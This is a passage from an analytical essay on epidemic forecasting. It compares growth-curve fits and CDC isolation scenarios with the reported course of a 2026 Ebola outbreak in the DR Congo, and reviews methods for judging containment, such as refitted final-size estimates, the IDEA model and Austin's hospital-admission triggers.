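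With those values, the formula for the Richards inflection point predicts that daily cases peak when the total reaches about a fifth of *K*, or roughly 4,700 cases. The real total passed 4,700 in mid-August, close to the date the government later gave for the peak. The match may be luck, because the data hardly constrained *K*. But the limit on *a* excluded the only curve that levels off at a total the epidemic has not yet passed.

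Mwenebitu and colleagues projected cases to mid-January 2027 by extending the logistic and Gompertz fits. They added a third scenario in which cases kept rising by 47.6 a day, the average for the first two weeks of July.

| Scenario | 14 August | 14 October | 14 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2,388 | 2,434 | 2,435 |
| Gompertz | 2,898 | 3,428 | 3,508 |
| Constant daily cases | 3,550 | 6,456 | 10,839 |
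| Reported | 4,381 (by 9 August) | 9,144 (by 12 October) | 12,668 (by 4 December) |

*Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* gives a count for 9 August that exceeded all three one-month forecasts at least five days early. The count was also above the Gompertz curve's 95% range for January (3,049 to 4,110), within four weeks of that six-month forecast.

By 12 October the case total was 3.8 times the logistic figure for that week, 2.7 times the Gompertz figure and 1.4 times the figure for constant daily cases. At that autumn's pace, it passed 10,839 in early November, more than two months earlier than in the highest scenario. An official who treated the three scenarios as low, middle and high estimates would have planned for too few cases even with the high one.

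An August preprint of the study had given somewhat higher January totals, 2,624 for the logistic curve and 3,942 for the Gompertz, so the revision moved both curves further from the outcome. The October count was still 2.4 times the preprint's three-month Gompertz figure of 3,787. The revision did improve the labels. It renamed the logistic scenario from "rapid containment" to "logistic saturation", which is more accurate because nothing in the formula represents containment.

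The preprint also included a second, Bayesian Gompertz fit, which put K at about 2,400. Its 95% range for January was 1,948 to 2,839, which did not overlap the bootstrap range of 3,519 to 4,668 around the main Gompertz forecast, even though both fits used the same formula. Mwenebitu and colleagues left the Bayesian result out of the journal version, writing that it did not alter any conclusion.

### Daily cases were still rising

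With the published parameters, daily cases peak in the last week of June on both the logistic and Gompertz curves, at about 45 a day. The next table compares the slope of each curve with the rise in the reported totals.

| Period | Reported cases a day | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–18 June | 30 | 42 | 41 |
| 18–23 June | 37 | 46 | 43 |
| 23–27 June | 39 | 47 | 44 |
| 27 June–3 July | 42 | 45 | 44 |
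| 3–8 July | 53 | 40 | 42 |
| 8–14 July | 47 | 33 | 40 |

Reported daily cases rose through most of the period, but both curves showed them falling from late June. The curves still appear to fit the cumulative totals well because they rose too fast in June and too slowly in July, and these errors largely cancelled out. Officials who simply subtracted each total from the next would have seen no sign of a peak.

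Mwenebitu and colleagues were wary of such subtraction, and a laboratory clearing a backlog could easily produce one high week. But the last two intervals both had higher counts than any of the first four, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in June.

Wider testing could also have inflated the counts after mid-July, but it probably doesn't explain much of the rise, because deaths grew faster than cases. Confirmed deaths rose 232% between 14 July and 22 August, from 796 to 2,642, while confirmed cases rose 166%. Some of the people who died had fallen ill before mid-July, but if laboratories had mainly been finding milder infections they had previously missed, deaths should have grown more slowly than cases.

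Mwenebitu and colleagues refitted the Gompertz curve to data ending on 22 June, 27 June, 3 July and 8 July, and compared each forecast for 14 July with the actual total. All four forecasts were too low, by 27.0%, 21.9%, 12.2% and 5.6% respectively.

Much of the apparent improvement in accuracy came from shorter forecast periods, because most of the cases in the 14 July total had already been reported when the later forecasts were made. The 27 June forecast missed 57% of the new cases reported over the next 17 days. The 8 July forecast covered only six days and still missed 42% of new cases.

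Mwenebitu and colleagues pointed out that the four tests did not establish a general pattern because they shared a target date and much of their data. They wrote that later totals far above the July scenarios would strengthen the evidence that the curves forecast too few cases. The August counts, which they left out because they had fixed the end date of their analysis at 14 July, were far above those scenarios.

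### CDC's June scenarios

Five weeks before the growth-curve data ended, the CDC published much more alarming projections, the isolation scenarios of Mooring and colleagues. The scenarios started from an assumed number of deaths by 24 May, which each simulated outbreak had to match.

The true number of deaths was very uncertain. By 24 May the government had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths, so Mooring and colleagues repeated the exercise for 50, 100 and 200 deaths. In the model, they isolated 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients from that date, on average two days after symptoms began. They assumed that patients infected nobody else once isolated.

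With 20% of patients isolated, the chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August was 65% if there had been 50 deaths and 76% if there had been 100. The initial number of deaths mattered even more when isolation was high. With 70% isolated, 94% of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases if there had been 50 deaths, but only 58% did if there had been 200. An official deciding how many isolation beds to build therefore also needed to know how many people had already died unnoticed.

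The median starting R in the model was 2.51. In its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) called this relatively high. An earlier study estimated an R of 1.37 (95% range 0.85 to 2.02) for a 2012 outbreak of the same virus in the same country.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the choice. If isolation stopped all transmission from the patients it reached, isolating 20% of them would reduce R from 2.51 to about 2.0, or from 1.37 to about 1.1. Over three months, or about six generations of infection, new cases per generation would grow 64-fold with an R of 2.0 and not quite double with an R of 1.1. Health workers would have to isolate 60% of patients to bring R down to one from 2.51, and 27% to bring it down from 1.37.

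ECDC's criticism is reasonable but not decisive. The modelling group Epiforecasts estimated R for the 2026 epidemic itself at 1.29 to 3.06, a range that includes both values. ECDC also objected that the model left out changes in behaviour, such as people avoiding the sick. The CDC's 2014 projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone had the same weakness. Mooring and colleagues listed both problems as limitations.

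### Why the August count does not settle it

ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports 5,514 confirmed cases as of 22 August, the last day of the CDC's scenarios. At face value, that total resembles the scenario with 70% isolation, which might suggest either that the response had isolated most patients or that the CDC had exaggerated the danger.

The first conclusion is almost certainly wrong. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease*, found that 59% of confirmed deaths in the three weeks to 21 August occurred outside Ebola treatment units. Many infected people were never recorded. Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) said in August that only 30–40% of cases were being found and reported (Health Policy Watch, *Ebola outbreak may be three times the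 official size*). In the CDC's model, only detected patients are isolated, so if Boum's figure was right, no more than 40% of cases can have been isolated.

The second conclusion depends on how many infections the count missed, because the CDC's model simulated all cases and the government's total includes only confirmed ones. If Boum's range is right, 5,514 confirmed cases would mean about 13,800 to 18,400 actual ones. In June, Epiforecasts estimated that infections were 3.0 to 10.2 times the reported number. Applying that ratio to the August count gives 16,500 to 56,000 infections. The ratio may well have changed over the summer as laboratories did more testing, but on these figures the real total could have been above or below 20,000.

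The epidemic looks worse when measured by deaths than by cases. Of the CDC's simulations that assumed 50 deaths by 24 May and 70% isolation, 90% had fewer than 2,000 deaths by 22 August, and the rest all had a starting R above the median. With 20% isolation, 69% had at least 4,000 deaths. Confirmed deaths had reached 2,642 by 22 August, which is probably also too low, since some people died without being tested.

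The CDC's scenarios would have been hard to judge even with a complete count. Kabasele and colleagues had no current figure for the share of patients whom health workers isolated promptly, so nobody could say which scenario had come closest to the real conditions. Missed infections cannot account for the gap between the growth curves and the later reports, however, because Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted the curves to confirmed cases and projected confirmed cases.

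### Whether the epidemic had peaked

On 11 September the government announced that the epidemic was "under control" and had peaked at the start of the third week of August. According to Xinhua's *DR Congo says Ebola outbreak "under control" despite persistent risks* (2026), the government cited slower transmission in parts of Ituri and ten health zones (local health districts) with no new cases for at least 21 days. allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak Slows in Parts of DR Congo but Crisis Remains Severe* (2026) reports that daily cases had dropped from around 120 to nearly 80. Official totals show a smaller drop, from an average of 87 new cases a day in mid-August to 79 over the following weeks, so daily cases probably reached 120 on only a few days.

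Three days before the announcement, the WHO had written that the outbreak "remains uncontrolled and increasingly heterogeneous". A former health minister, Jean-Jacques Mbungani Mbanda, warned that areas could peak at different times and that the curve showed only detected cases. The government had just confirmed a case in a seventh province, Sud-Ubangi, which borders none of the six affected earlier.

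On 17 September the head of Africa CDC, Jean Kaseya, said the data were not enough to confirm a peak, because earlier declines had been followed by new increases. According to Xinhua's *Peak of DR Congo Ebola outbreak not yet confirmed* (2026), he first wanted complete and comparable data showing a sustained decline in cases, down to the level of health zones and smaller areas. He also wanted evidence that officials were tracing contacts reliably, finding cases and community deaths quickly, and preventing spread to new places. Officials were then following about 32,000 contacts, roughly 27% of the number they should have been following.

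These conditions are much stricter than requiring a fall in national daily cases, and the provincial figures show why they were sensible. The next table gives estimates of new daily cases in Ituri and elsewhere, based on Ituri's share of the national total, which was 90% on 14 July, 84% on 21 August, 78% in mid-September and 67% on 1 December.

| Period | Ituri | All other provinces | Whole country |
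|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July–21 August | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| 21 August–mid-September | 47 | 31 | 78 |
| Mid-September–1 December | 34 | 33 | 66 |

National daily cases fell by about a quarter. In Ituri they fell by more than half, while in the rest of the country, mostly North Kivu, they nearly doubled. A curve fitted to the national total would have shown a single, slowly declining epidemic. Mwenebitu and colleagues had warned that national totals could hide such differences, but they could not fit a separate curve for each health zone because the situation reports did not give case counts by date at that level.

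The national decline also depended on what happened next in North Kivu. If cases outside Ituri had kept growing as they had between August and mid-September, those provinces would have reported more than 150 a day by December, and the national count would have passed its August peak. Instead, cases there levelled off at a little over 30 a day. The national curve in mid-September gave no information about which would happen.

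Kabasele and colleagues found that 64% of treatment beds were occupied nationally, within the target of under 80%, but occupancy was as high as 140% in some places. An official who planned beds from the national figure would have seen spare capacity and missed these local shortages. A few weeks later, in mid-September, North Kivu had 316 patients for 220 beds.

The health minister, Samuel Roger Kamba, went further on 2 October, saying in allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) that the peak was behind them and that the epidemic could no longer escape the authorities. Africa CDC later came to agree in part. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak slows as hotspots shift* (2026) quotes Kaseya on 14 October saying that the curve had been starting to decline for two weeks. He added that the epicentre was gradually moving from Ituri to North Kivu and that contact tracing still had serious gaps.

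The decline did not last, and by the end of October the country was confirming 400 to 500 cases a week, with no clear trend. ABC News reported that Boghuma Titanji, an infectious disease specialist at Emory University, told the Associated Press the epidemic was at a plateau with "a very, very high set point". Fewer than a quarter of new patients were known contacts of earlier ones, so most were catching the virus through chains of infection that health workers had not found.

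The minister has so far been right that cases peaked in August, as no later average in the official totals has returned to that level. But the outbreak was still not under control. Daily cases were flat, which means each patient was still infecting about one other person, and the country confirmed another 3,500 cases between 12 October and 4 December.

A growth curve is especially misleading during a plateau. The cumulative total's growth rate fell by a third, from 0.78% a day between mid-September and mid-October to 0.52% a day in late November and early December, although daily cases had barely changed. On a logistic or Gompertz curve, daily cases are flat only at the peak, so a forecaster who fitted either curve to the recent weeks would conclude that cases were peaking and about to decline. The logistic would put the final total, K, at about 25,000, twice the current total, and the Gompertz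 would put it at about 34,000. Neither estimate would be based on evidence that a decline was coming.

Official statements in early December still differed on whether the outbreak was slowing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) describes transmission as high and sustained, with active spread in 44 of the 69 affected health zones. Herriman's *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (2026) lists 30 new cases in North Kivu and 27 in Ituri on 1 December. On 7 December, the health ministry said that new cases were declining and that four of the eight affected provinces had reported none for more than 42 days. It also said that Ituri and North Kivu accounted for 94.1% of cases in the previous three weeks. Both accounts can be true, since the four provinces without recent cases had contributed very few to begin with.

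The day before the ministry's statement, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that fighting and attacks on health workers were speeding up transmission, and that containing the virus would become "nearly impossible" unless the violence stopped. The growth curves have no term for a war that prevents health workers from reaching patients, and the CDC's model accounts for it only through the share of patients isolated.

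### Money and the response

The CDC used its scenarios to argue for a large and rapid response. Mooring and colleagues wrote that the response could require resources comparable to those used in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. The American press presented the report the same way, for example under the headline *Ebola outbreak could rival the worst on record unless world acts* (Stein and Godoy, 2026).

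There is no direct evidence that the projections led donors to promise more money. International pledges rose afterwards, from $1.656 billion in June to $3.045 billion by mid-October, but confirmed cases rose from hundreds to more than 9,000 over the same period, which would have alarmed donors even without a model. The pledges were slow to turn into a response, since donors had paid out only 31.6% of the October total. Kaseya also asked for more openness about how the money was being spent.

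The growth-curve study came too late to influence the summer's decisions much. The preprint appeared on 18 August, when the case count had already passed both of its curves, and the journal version appeared on 6 October. The government based its argument for a peak on reported cases and quiet health zones, and there is no sign that ministers used a fitted K. If they had relied on one in July, they would have expected at most about 1,400 more cases and had little reason to add beds in North Kivu.

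By September the CDC was judging the response against operational targets, and Kabasele and colleagues found that nearly all of them were unmet. Health workers were identifying 10.6 contacts per case, against a target of at least 20, and had tested 72% of validated suspected cases, against a target of over 90%. Only 49% of affected health zones had a safe burial team. These figures showed specific gaps that funding could close, which could not be seen in a national curve or a projected total.

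In late October researchers were preparing new projections, and experts disagreed about whether the epidemic could become the largest Ebola epidemic in history. On 25 November, with that question still open, Africa CDC and the WHO published a plan for the period to May 2027 that put the cost of the next phase at $1.58 billion. Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) reports that the two agencies described the epidemic as still in an "acute phase", more than two months after the government had declared it under control.

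## Reading containment from successive forecasts

Refitting a growth curve as data arrive produces a series of estimates of the epidemic's final size, K. Changes in K across the series might be a better guide to containment than any single estimate. Chowell and colleagues took a rising K in Sierra Leone and Guinea in 2014 as a sign of high transmission. Other researchers have turned the idea into explicit rules, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. All of these rules share a problem, because K also changes when the fitted curve has the wrong shape, even if containment stays the same.

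### Meta-projections

Xydas and Kostas (2020), in *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of COVID-19 outbreak severity*, fitted a Richards curve to a country's first 10 or 20 days of cumulative cases, then refitted it with each additional day of data up to 20 April 2020. They called the resulting histories of K and the other parameters "meta-projections". If the parameters converge, the forecast deserves more confidence. If they drift or jump, either transmission is changing or the curve is unsuitable.

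| Country | History of K | Interpretation in April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Converged | Epidemic contained |
| Cyprus | Constant | Possibly stable containment |
| Greece, Iran | Falling | Past the peak, convergence expected within days |
| United States, Italy, Spain | Rising | Apparently past the peak, final total still unclear |
| Sweden, Belgium | Erratic | Near the peak, with possible reporting problems or local outbreaks |

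Xydas and Kostas added that the rising K in the United States could mean that transmission was not under control. The warning was reasonable, since the American total later grew far beyond the April forecasts. But K was also rising in Italy and Spain, where daily cases kept falling into June. The method did worse in Iran, where K was falling but daily cases began to climb again in early May and passed their spring peak in June.

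For the United States, a simple transmission model gave a K that rose in the same way, and Xydas and Kostas concluded that the rise was not an artifact of the Richards curve. This is weak support because the model's population is only the part of the country that the disease reaches, so the model levels off much as a growth curve does, and because both were fitted to the same counts.

### The reliability ratio

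In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) divided the forecast K by the number of cases reported so far to judge when the forecast becomes trustworthy. This ratio is 2 at the halfway point of the fitted curve and approaches 1 as the epidemic ends.

To calibrate the ratio, they took Chinese provinces where the epidemic had ended and fitted a curve to the first 10 days of data, then the first 11, and so on. Early estimates of K were typically 10 to 50 times too high but came down within 10 to 20 days. From these results they inferred that when the ratio is below 2, the estimate of K should be close to the truth. When it is between 2 and 3, the estimate should be at most twice the true value. When it is far above 3, the estimate could be 5 to 30 times too high, or worse.

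They then applied the rules to the rest of the world, using data up to 27 March 2020.

| Country | Ratio | Forecast K | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.68 | 272,177 | 4.03 million by 24 July |
| Brazil | 1.55 | 5,288 | About 2.3 million by 24 July |
| Sweden | 1.90 | 5,818 | About 79,000 by 24 July |
| New Zealand | 5.17 | 1,904 | About 1,500 at the end of the first wave |

Under the rules, the Brazilian and Swedish forecasts were reliable and the American one was, if anything, too high. But Brazil and the United States both passed their forecast totals within about a week. The New Zealand forecast, classed as unreliable, was only about a quarter too high.

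The rules failed because they were based on epidemics that had all ended, under some of the strictest containment measures in the world. In such a sample, a falling ratio is always followed by the end of the epidemic. Elsewhere, a low ratio may mean only that reported cases have grown more slowly for a few days. Tátrai and Várallyay also excluded places where the counts no longer followed the curve, such as South Korea. They stated that their forecasts assumed constant testing and behaviour, but the ratio cannot show whether that assumption holds.

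Although their curve has "logistic" in its name, its early cases grow as a power of time instead of exponentially, and its decline has a longer tail than that of the usual logistic. A cut-off of 3 therefore may not apply to an ordinary logistic fit.

### Predictive monitoring of end dates

Jianxi Luo of the Singapore University of Technology and Design tracked the forecast end date instead of K. *When Will COVID-19 End?* (Luo, 2020) describes a website launched on 18 April 2020 that used Milan Batista's software to fit a simple transmission model to each country's cumulative cases every day. The website gave three forecast end dates for each country: the days when cases would reach 97% of the model's final total, 99% of that total, and the last case.

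The site's forecasts changed constantly. Luo (2020), in *Predictive Monitoring of COVID-19*, argued that these changes were signals of shifts in policy, behaviour or testing, not errors. The main examples compare forecasts made on 21 and 28 April. For Singapore, the first forecast put the peak in daily cases on 1 May, but the second put it before 28 April. Luo suggested that people had become more careful after the prime minister extended the lockdown on 21 April. For Italy, the predicted end dates moved later, which Luo attributed to slightly looser controls and behaviour.

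Neither explanation is convincing. Someone infected on 21 April would typically have taken about five days to develop symptoms and longer to get a test result, so the counts up to 28 April mostly reflect infections from before the announcement. Italy did not start reopening businesses until 4 May. A simpler explanation for the Italian shift is that cases were falling more slowly than they had risen, so each refit of a nearly symmetric curve gave a later end date.

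Luo also measured "volatility", the standard deviation of the last five forecast end dates. On 7 May, Switzerland had a near end date and low volatility, while Brazil had a distant one and high volatility. According to Luo, low volatility indicates that conditions are not changing, whether or not the forecast is accurate. But consecutive fits share nearly all their data, so some stability is automatic. American forecasts were also fairly stable on 7 May, a few weeks before cases began to rise again.

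Luo deliberately left out error ranges, arguing that an uncertain future offers no fixed target to measure error against. This makes the method very hard to test, because no result can count against it if every change in a forecast counts as a signal. Luo did warn that optimism about end dates was dangerous because it could lead people to relax their precautions.

### The IDEA model

Fisman, Hauck and colleagues (2013), in *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection*, proposed watching how quickly growth is being damped. IDEA stands for "incidence decay with exponential adjustment". The number of new cases in generation t is:

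I = (R₀ / (1 + d)^t)^t

Here R₀ is the starting reproduction number and d works like a discount rate in finance. Cases grow exponentially when d is zero, while a positive d means that growth slows with every generation, whatever the combination of causes. Santillana and colleagues later proved that this model is Farr's law in another form. Farr's second ratio, taken between neighbouring generations, equals 1/(1 + d)².

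The turning point follows from the logarithm of the formula:

ln I = t ln R₀ - t² ln(1 + d)

The first term pushes cases up and the second pulls them down. Cases peak when the slope of this expression, ln R₀ - 2t ln(1 + d), reaches zero, which happens at:

t = ln R₀ / (2 ln(1 + d))

The outbreak is over at twice that time, when new cases fall below one per generation. For small d, ln(1 + d) is close to d, so halving d doubles the time to the peak. Halving d affects the number of cases far more, because it roughly squares the size of the peak. The table shows this for an R₀ of 2.

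| d | Peak generation | New cases at the peak | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 12 | 92 |
| 0.02 | 17 or 18 | About 430 | About 5,400 |
| 0.01 | 35 | About 175,000 | About 3.1 million |
| 0 | Never | No peak | No limit |

In the fourth generation, the formula gives about 12 new cases with a d of 0.02 and about 14 with a d of 0.01. A difference of two cases would therefore separate a forecast total of 5,400 cases from one of 3.1 million. As d approaches zero, the data support the forecast total no better than they support K before the inflection point.

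Fisman and colleagues were more optimistic. In their simulations, the estimates settled within three or four generations when R₀ was no higher than 5, and the forecasts were then almost perfect. But the simulations left out chance, and the forecasts were best when control improved at the steady rate that IDEA assumes. *Understanding the early dynamics of the 2014 porcine epidemic diarrhea virus (PEDV) outbreak in Ontario* reports a success in a real but small outbreak. A fit to the first three generations projected 41 cases in total, and 37 had been observed by the end of April.

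One test of the model used pandemic influenza in Nunavut, in northern Canada, where an outbreak of 950 confirmed cases lasted 27 generations of five days each. With data from four generations, the model predicted that the outbreak would last 74 generations, about a year. With data from six, it predicted 15. Forecasts one generation ahead were much more accurate, with an average error of about 20%.

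They suggested using those forecast errors to judge whether the outbreak was under control. More cases than forecast would mean the outbreak was uncontrolled, and fewer would mean it was slowing. In Nunavut, cases exceeded the forecast in all but two generations. A model that forecasts too low explains this better than an outbreak that was almost never under control.

Their other signal was a change in d from one fit to the next. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the change grew when the second wave began. But d also rose sharply at the peak of simulated epidemics with a high R₀, from 0.054 to 0.069 in one example, because susceptible people were running out. Control was still improving at the same pace as before. A sudden change in d can therefore accompany the start of a new wave or the end of the current one, and an official would need other evidence to tell which.

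### Daily monitoring in northern Italy

Moirano, Richiardi and colleagues (2020), in *Approaches to Daily Monitoring of the SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak in Northern Italy*, used successive forecasts alongside a direct estimate of R to follow the outbreak in Lombardy, Veneto, Emilia-Romagna and Piedmont up to 30 April 2020. They fitted the generalised logistic and generalised Richards curves to daily cases.

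Refitting the curve with five more days of data greatly changed the Lombardy forecast. On 21 March, when the government closed all non-essential businesses, the generalised logistic curve predicted that cases would keep growing. By 26 March, the refitted curve captured the peak but predicted much too fast a decline. The forecasts became reasonable only after mid-April, once the data showed that cases were falling far more slowly than they had risen. An official could have read the first change as evidence that the closures had worked within days, and the later changes as evidence that containment was weakening.

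By 30 April the two curves agreed closely, at about 84,000 and 85,000 cases for Lombardy. The region slightly exceeded both figures before the end of May. Moirano and colleagues concluded that officials could use five-day forecasts to make decisions as the outbreak developed, but could interpret long-term forecasts only after the peak.

R was estimated by dividing each day's new cases by the cases of previous days, weighted by how infectious those earlier patients were expected to be that day. R started between 2 and 3 in all four regions. It dropped below one in early April in three of them and at the end of April in Piedmont. R also gave a false alarm in Veneto, where it jumped around 12 March after the number of tests increased by 28% in a day.

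### How K drifts when containment has not changed

An illustrative calculation, not taken from a published study, shows why a moving K is ambiguous. Suppose an epidemic follows a Gompertz curve exactly, with a true K of 10,000, and a forecaster fits a logistic curve to the current growth rate and its slope.

On the Gompertz curve, the growth rate is b ln(K/C), and each additional case lowers it by b/C. The logistic forecaster assumes that the growth rate will keep falling by that amount per case until it reaches zero. Dividing the growth rate by the slope gives the number of cases still to come, C ln(K/C). The estimated final size is therefore:

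C(1 + ln(K/C))

In the opposite case, the epidemic is logistic and the forecaster fits a Gompertz curve. The true growth rate is r(1 - C/K), and it falls by rC/K for each unit of increase in ln C. The forecaster extends that fall until the rate reaches zero, which takes another K/C - 1 units. The estimated final size is:

C exp(K/C - 1)

| Cases so far | Logistic fit to a Gompertz epidemic | Gompertz fit to a logistic epidemic |
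|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 8.1 million |
| 2,000 | 5,200 | 109,000 |
| 4,000 | 7,700 | 17,900 |
| 5,000 | 8,500 | 13,600 |
| 8,000 | 9,800 | 10,300 |

In the first case, K triples although the epidemic follows the same curve throughout, so an official who took a rising K as a warning would get a false alarm. The alarm would continue even after daily cases peaked. At the peak, there have been about 3,700 cases in total, and the logistic estimate of K is only 7,400 and still rising. K for Taiwan's SARS outbreak similarly rose while daily cases were falling.

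In the second case, the official gets false reassurance. K falls by 88% as cases rise from 2,000 to 5,000, which takes only a week if r is 0.2 a day. If the government had closed schools at 2,000 cases, the closure would appear to have prevented 95,000 infections, even if it had no effect.

The reliability ratio would not reveal either problem. In the Gompertz epidemic, the logistic ratio drops below 3 at about 1,350 cases, when K is about 4,060. The forecast at that stage is about 60% too low, whereas Tátrai and Várallyay would expect it to be too high, if anything.

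Real fits use the whole case history, not just the current slope, so the exact numbers would differ. For a Gompertz epidemic, a logistic fit would usually give an even lower K, because the growth rate fell more with each new case earlier in the epidemic.

The same calculation shows that the estimate of K depends only on the number of cases so far, C, and two growth rates that the official can read from the case table. Let g be the growth rate of the cumulative total and h the growth rate of *daily* cases. The fall in g per additional case is (g - h)/C, so the logistic estimate is C(1 + g/(g - h)) and the Gompertz estimate is C exp(g/(g - h)). When daily cases are flat, h is zero, and the estimates are 2C and about 2.7C. Both then rise with every new case, which correctly warns that the epidemic is not declining, but the flat daily counts already show this.

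K therefore adds very little as a signal of containment and is more useful for checking the choice of curve. If the logistic K keeps rising while the Gompertz K holds steady, the Gompertz curve is the better description so far, which R² and AIC often cannot establish. If both rise, growth is slowing less than either curve assumes, and the forecaster should publish neither forecast. Well after the peak, K can also give a rough estimate of how many more patients to expect if the measures stay in place.

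### Signals that do not need a final size

The simplest alternative is the growth rate of daily cases, which is positive while an epidemic is expanding and negative while it is shrinking. Comparing one week's cases with the next removes most weekend effects. The growth rate would have shown no peak in the Congolese data of early July 2026, although both fitted curves showed one.

R contains much the same information but accounts for the time between infections, which makes it easier to compare with a target. It is also less sensitive than K to unrecorded cases. If laboratories find a constant half of all infections, the estimate of K is half what it should be, but the estimate of R is unchanged because the missing half cancels out.

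R has a wide error range when it is close to one. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* puts R in Austin, Texas, at 0.91 on 6 April 2020, after the city's stay-at-home order, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 1.3. The top of the range never fell below one that month, so the data could not rule out slow growth. Texas began reopening on 1 May, and R reached 1.7 on 6 June.

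Forecasts a few weeks ahead help hospitals prepare, and researchers can soon check them. *Key data for outbreak evaluation*, which draws lessons from Ebola, recommends projecting no more than two or three generations of cases ahead. That is 30 to 45 days for Ebola, which has a 15-day generation, and about two weeks at most for COVID-19. A group of three modelling teams that advised Austria's government published only short-term forecasts. In *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*, the group explains that policymakers find it hard to tell a long-term "what if" calculation from a forecast.

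For a disease such as Ebola or SARS, the share of new patients already on contact lists measures containment more directly. Health workers can isolate a known contact as soon as symptoms begin, while a patient from an unknown chain of infection has probably been infecting others before being found. The low share of known contacts among new patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in late October 2026 was a clear sign of poor control, even though daily cases had stopped rising.

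A high share of cases with a known source is weak evidence of containment unless doctors also test people with no known contact. In Toronto in 2003, the SARS case definition excluded most patients without a known contact, so nearly every recognised patient had a known source while the disease spread unnoticed.

Hospital admissions are useful for a common disease that overwhelms contact tracing, as COVID-19 did. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) preferred them to case counts, which changed with the availability of tests, and to deaths, which came too late. Admissions still lag behind infections by a week or more, and reporting delays can lengthen that lag.

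### Austin's hospital triggers

Austin based its COVID-19 policy on hospital admissions. At the request of the mayor and the county judge, Duque and colleagues first calculated when the city should return to a lockdown. Under their rule, the city would lock down when the seven-day average of daily admissions exceeded 80, or 215 from October 2020, when they projected that more people would be immune. A more cautious trigger of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but would have added over 150 days of lockdown.

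The city adopted a staged alert system on 13 May 2020. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) explain how they chose its triggers, using an analysis that starts in October 2020. Hospitals then had about 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients, 331 of them in intensive care. If 30% of patients needed intensive care, those 331 beds would be full at about 1,100 patients, well before the hospitals ran out of ordinary beds. The researchers therefore designed the triggers around intensive care capacity.

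Researchers simulated a year of transmission 300 times for each possible set of hospital-admission triggers for changing stages. Each stage reduced transmission by an amount estimated from Austin's hospital data. They weighted each day in a stage ten times as heavily as a day in the stage below, then looked for the triggers with the lowest total weight that kept intensive care within capacity in at least 95% of simulations. Under the resulting triggers, the city would move to the yellow stage at 10 admissions a day, orange at 20 and red, a stay-at-home order, at 120. It would step down when admissions fell below the same levels, after at least two weeks in a stage.

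The table compares these triggers with four alternatives in a fresh set of simulations.

| Policy | Trigger for the strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| Designed around all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 |
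| Based on France's system | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 38% | 39 |
| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

The French rule did worse than the recommended one on both measures. Intensive care beds fill some time after admissions rise, so the lockdown came too late to prevent an overflow and then had to last longer. The comparison somewhat favours the recommended triggers, because they were chosen and tested with the same model.

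The system was also tested in practice when hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200 in October 2020, because of staff shortages and more patients with other illnesses. Yang and colleagues recalculated and lowered the triggers for orange and red. The city moved to red on 23 December, and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. A growth curve could not have accounted for the lost beds, because K depends only on cases.

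By March 2021, Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had reported 73 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas. The triggers may have contributed, but the comparison does not adjust for differences in age, wealth or behaviour.

The triggers still depend on a transmission model, and on people following the rules as closely as they had before. Even the red stage had an estimated R of 1.02 in a population with no immunity, so it could shrink the epidemic only because some residents had already been infected. If people had complied less, admissions could have kept rising after the city moved to red. But the city would have seen this in the daily counts, and Yang and colleagues checked the model's assumptions against new data every week.

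## Choosing measures when the models disagree

Officials can tell from hospital admissions, contact lists and the growth of daily cases that an epidemic is out of control. Whether a stronger measure is worthwhile depends on how many cases are still to come, and models' forecasts of that number can differ by a factor of ten. Officials can make a reasonable choice without knowing which model is right.

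### The decision rule

Officials should strengthen measures when the harm they expect to avert exceeds the cost of the measures. If C is the number of cases so far and K is the forecast final number without new measures, then measures that avert a share f of future cases would prevent f(K - C) cases. A large K therefore supports stronger measures only to the extent that they can still prevent cases.

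Suppose the measures cost as much as 4,000 cases would, so they must prevent more than 4,000 cases to be worthwhile. If K is 40,000 and the epidemic has already reached 36,000 cases, measures that avert 60% of the remaining cases would prevent only 2,400. At 2,000 cases, the same measures would prevent 22,800. Weaker measures that avert only 10% of the remaining cases would prevent 3,800 at that stage, slightly too few to justify the same cost.

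A growth curve supplies only K, so officials have to take f from a transmission model or from experience elsewhere. They need the K expected without the new measures, which may be higher than a fitted K. Someone also has to convert lost income, missed schooling and delayed treatment for other diseases into an equivalent number of cases, which is a value judgement.

### Three models, one decision

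In this example, an epidemic has caused 2,000 cases so far, and containment measures would avert 60% of future cases at a cost equal to that of 4,000 cases. The logistic and Gompertz totals below come from extending a growth rate that fell from 10% to 7% a day. The total of 40,000 is for an epidemic that does not level off early.

| Model | Final size, K | Future cases | Cases averted |
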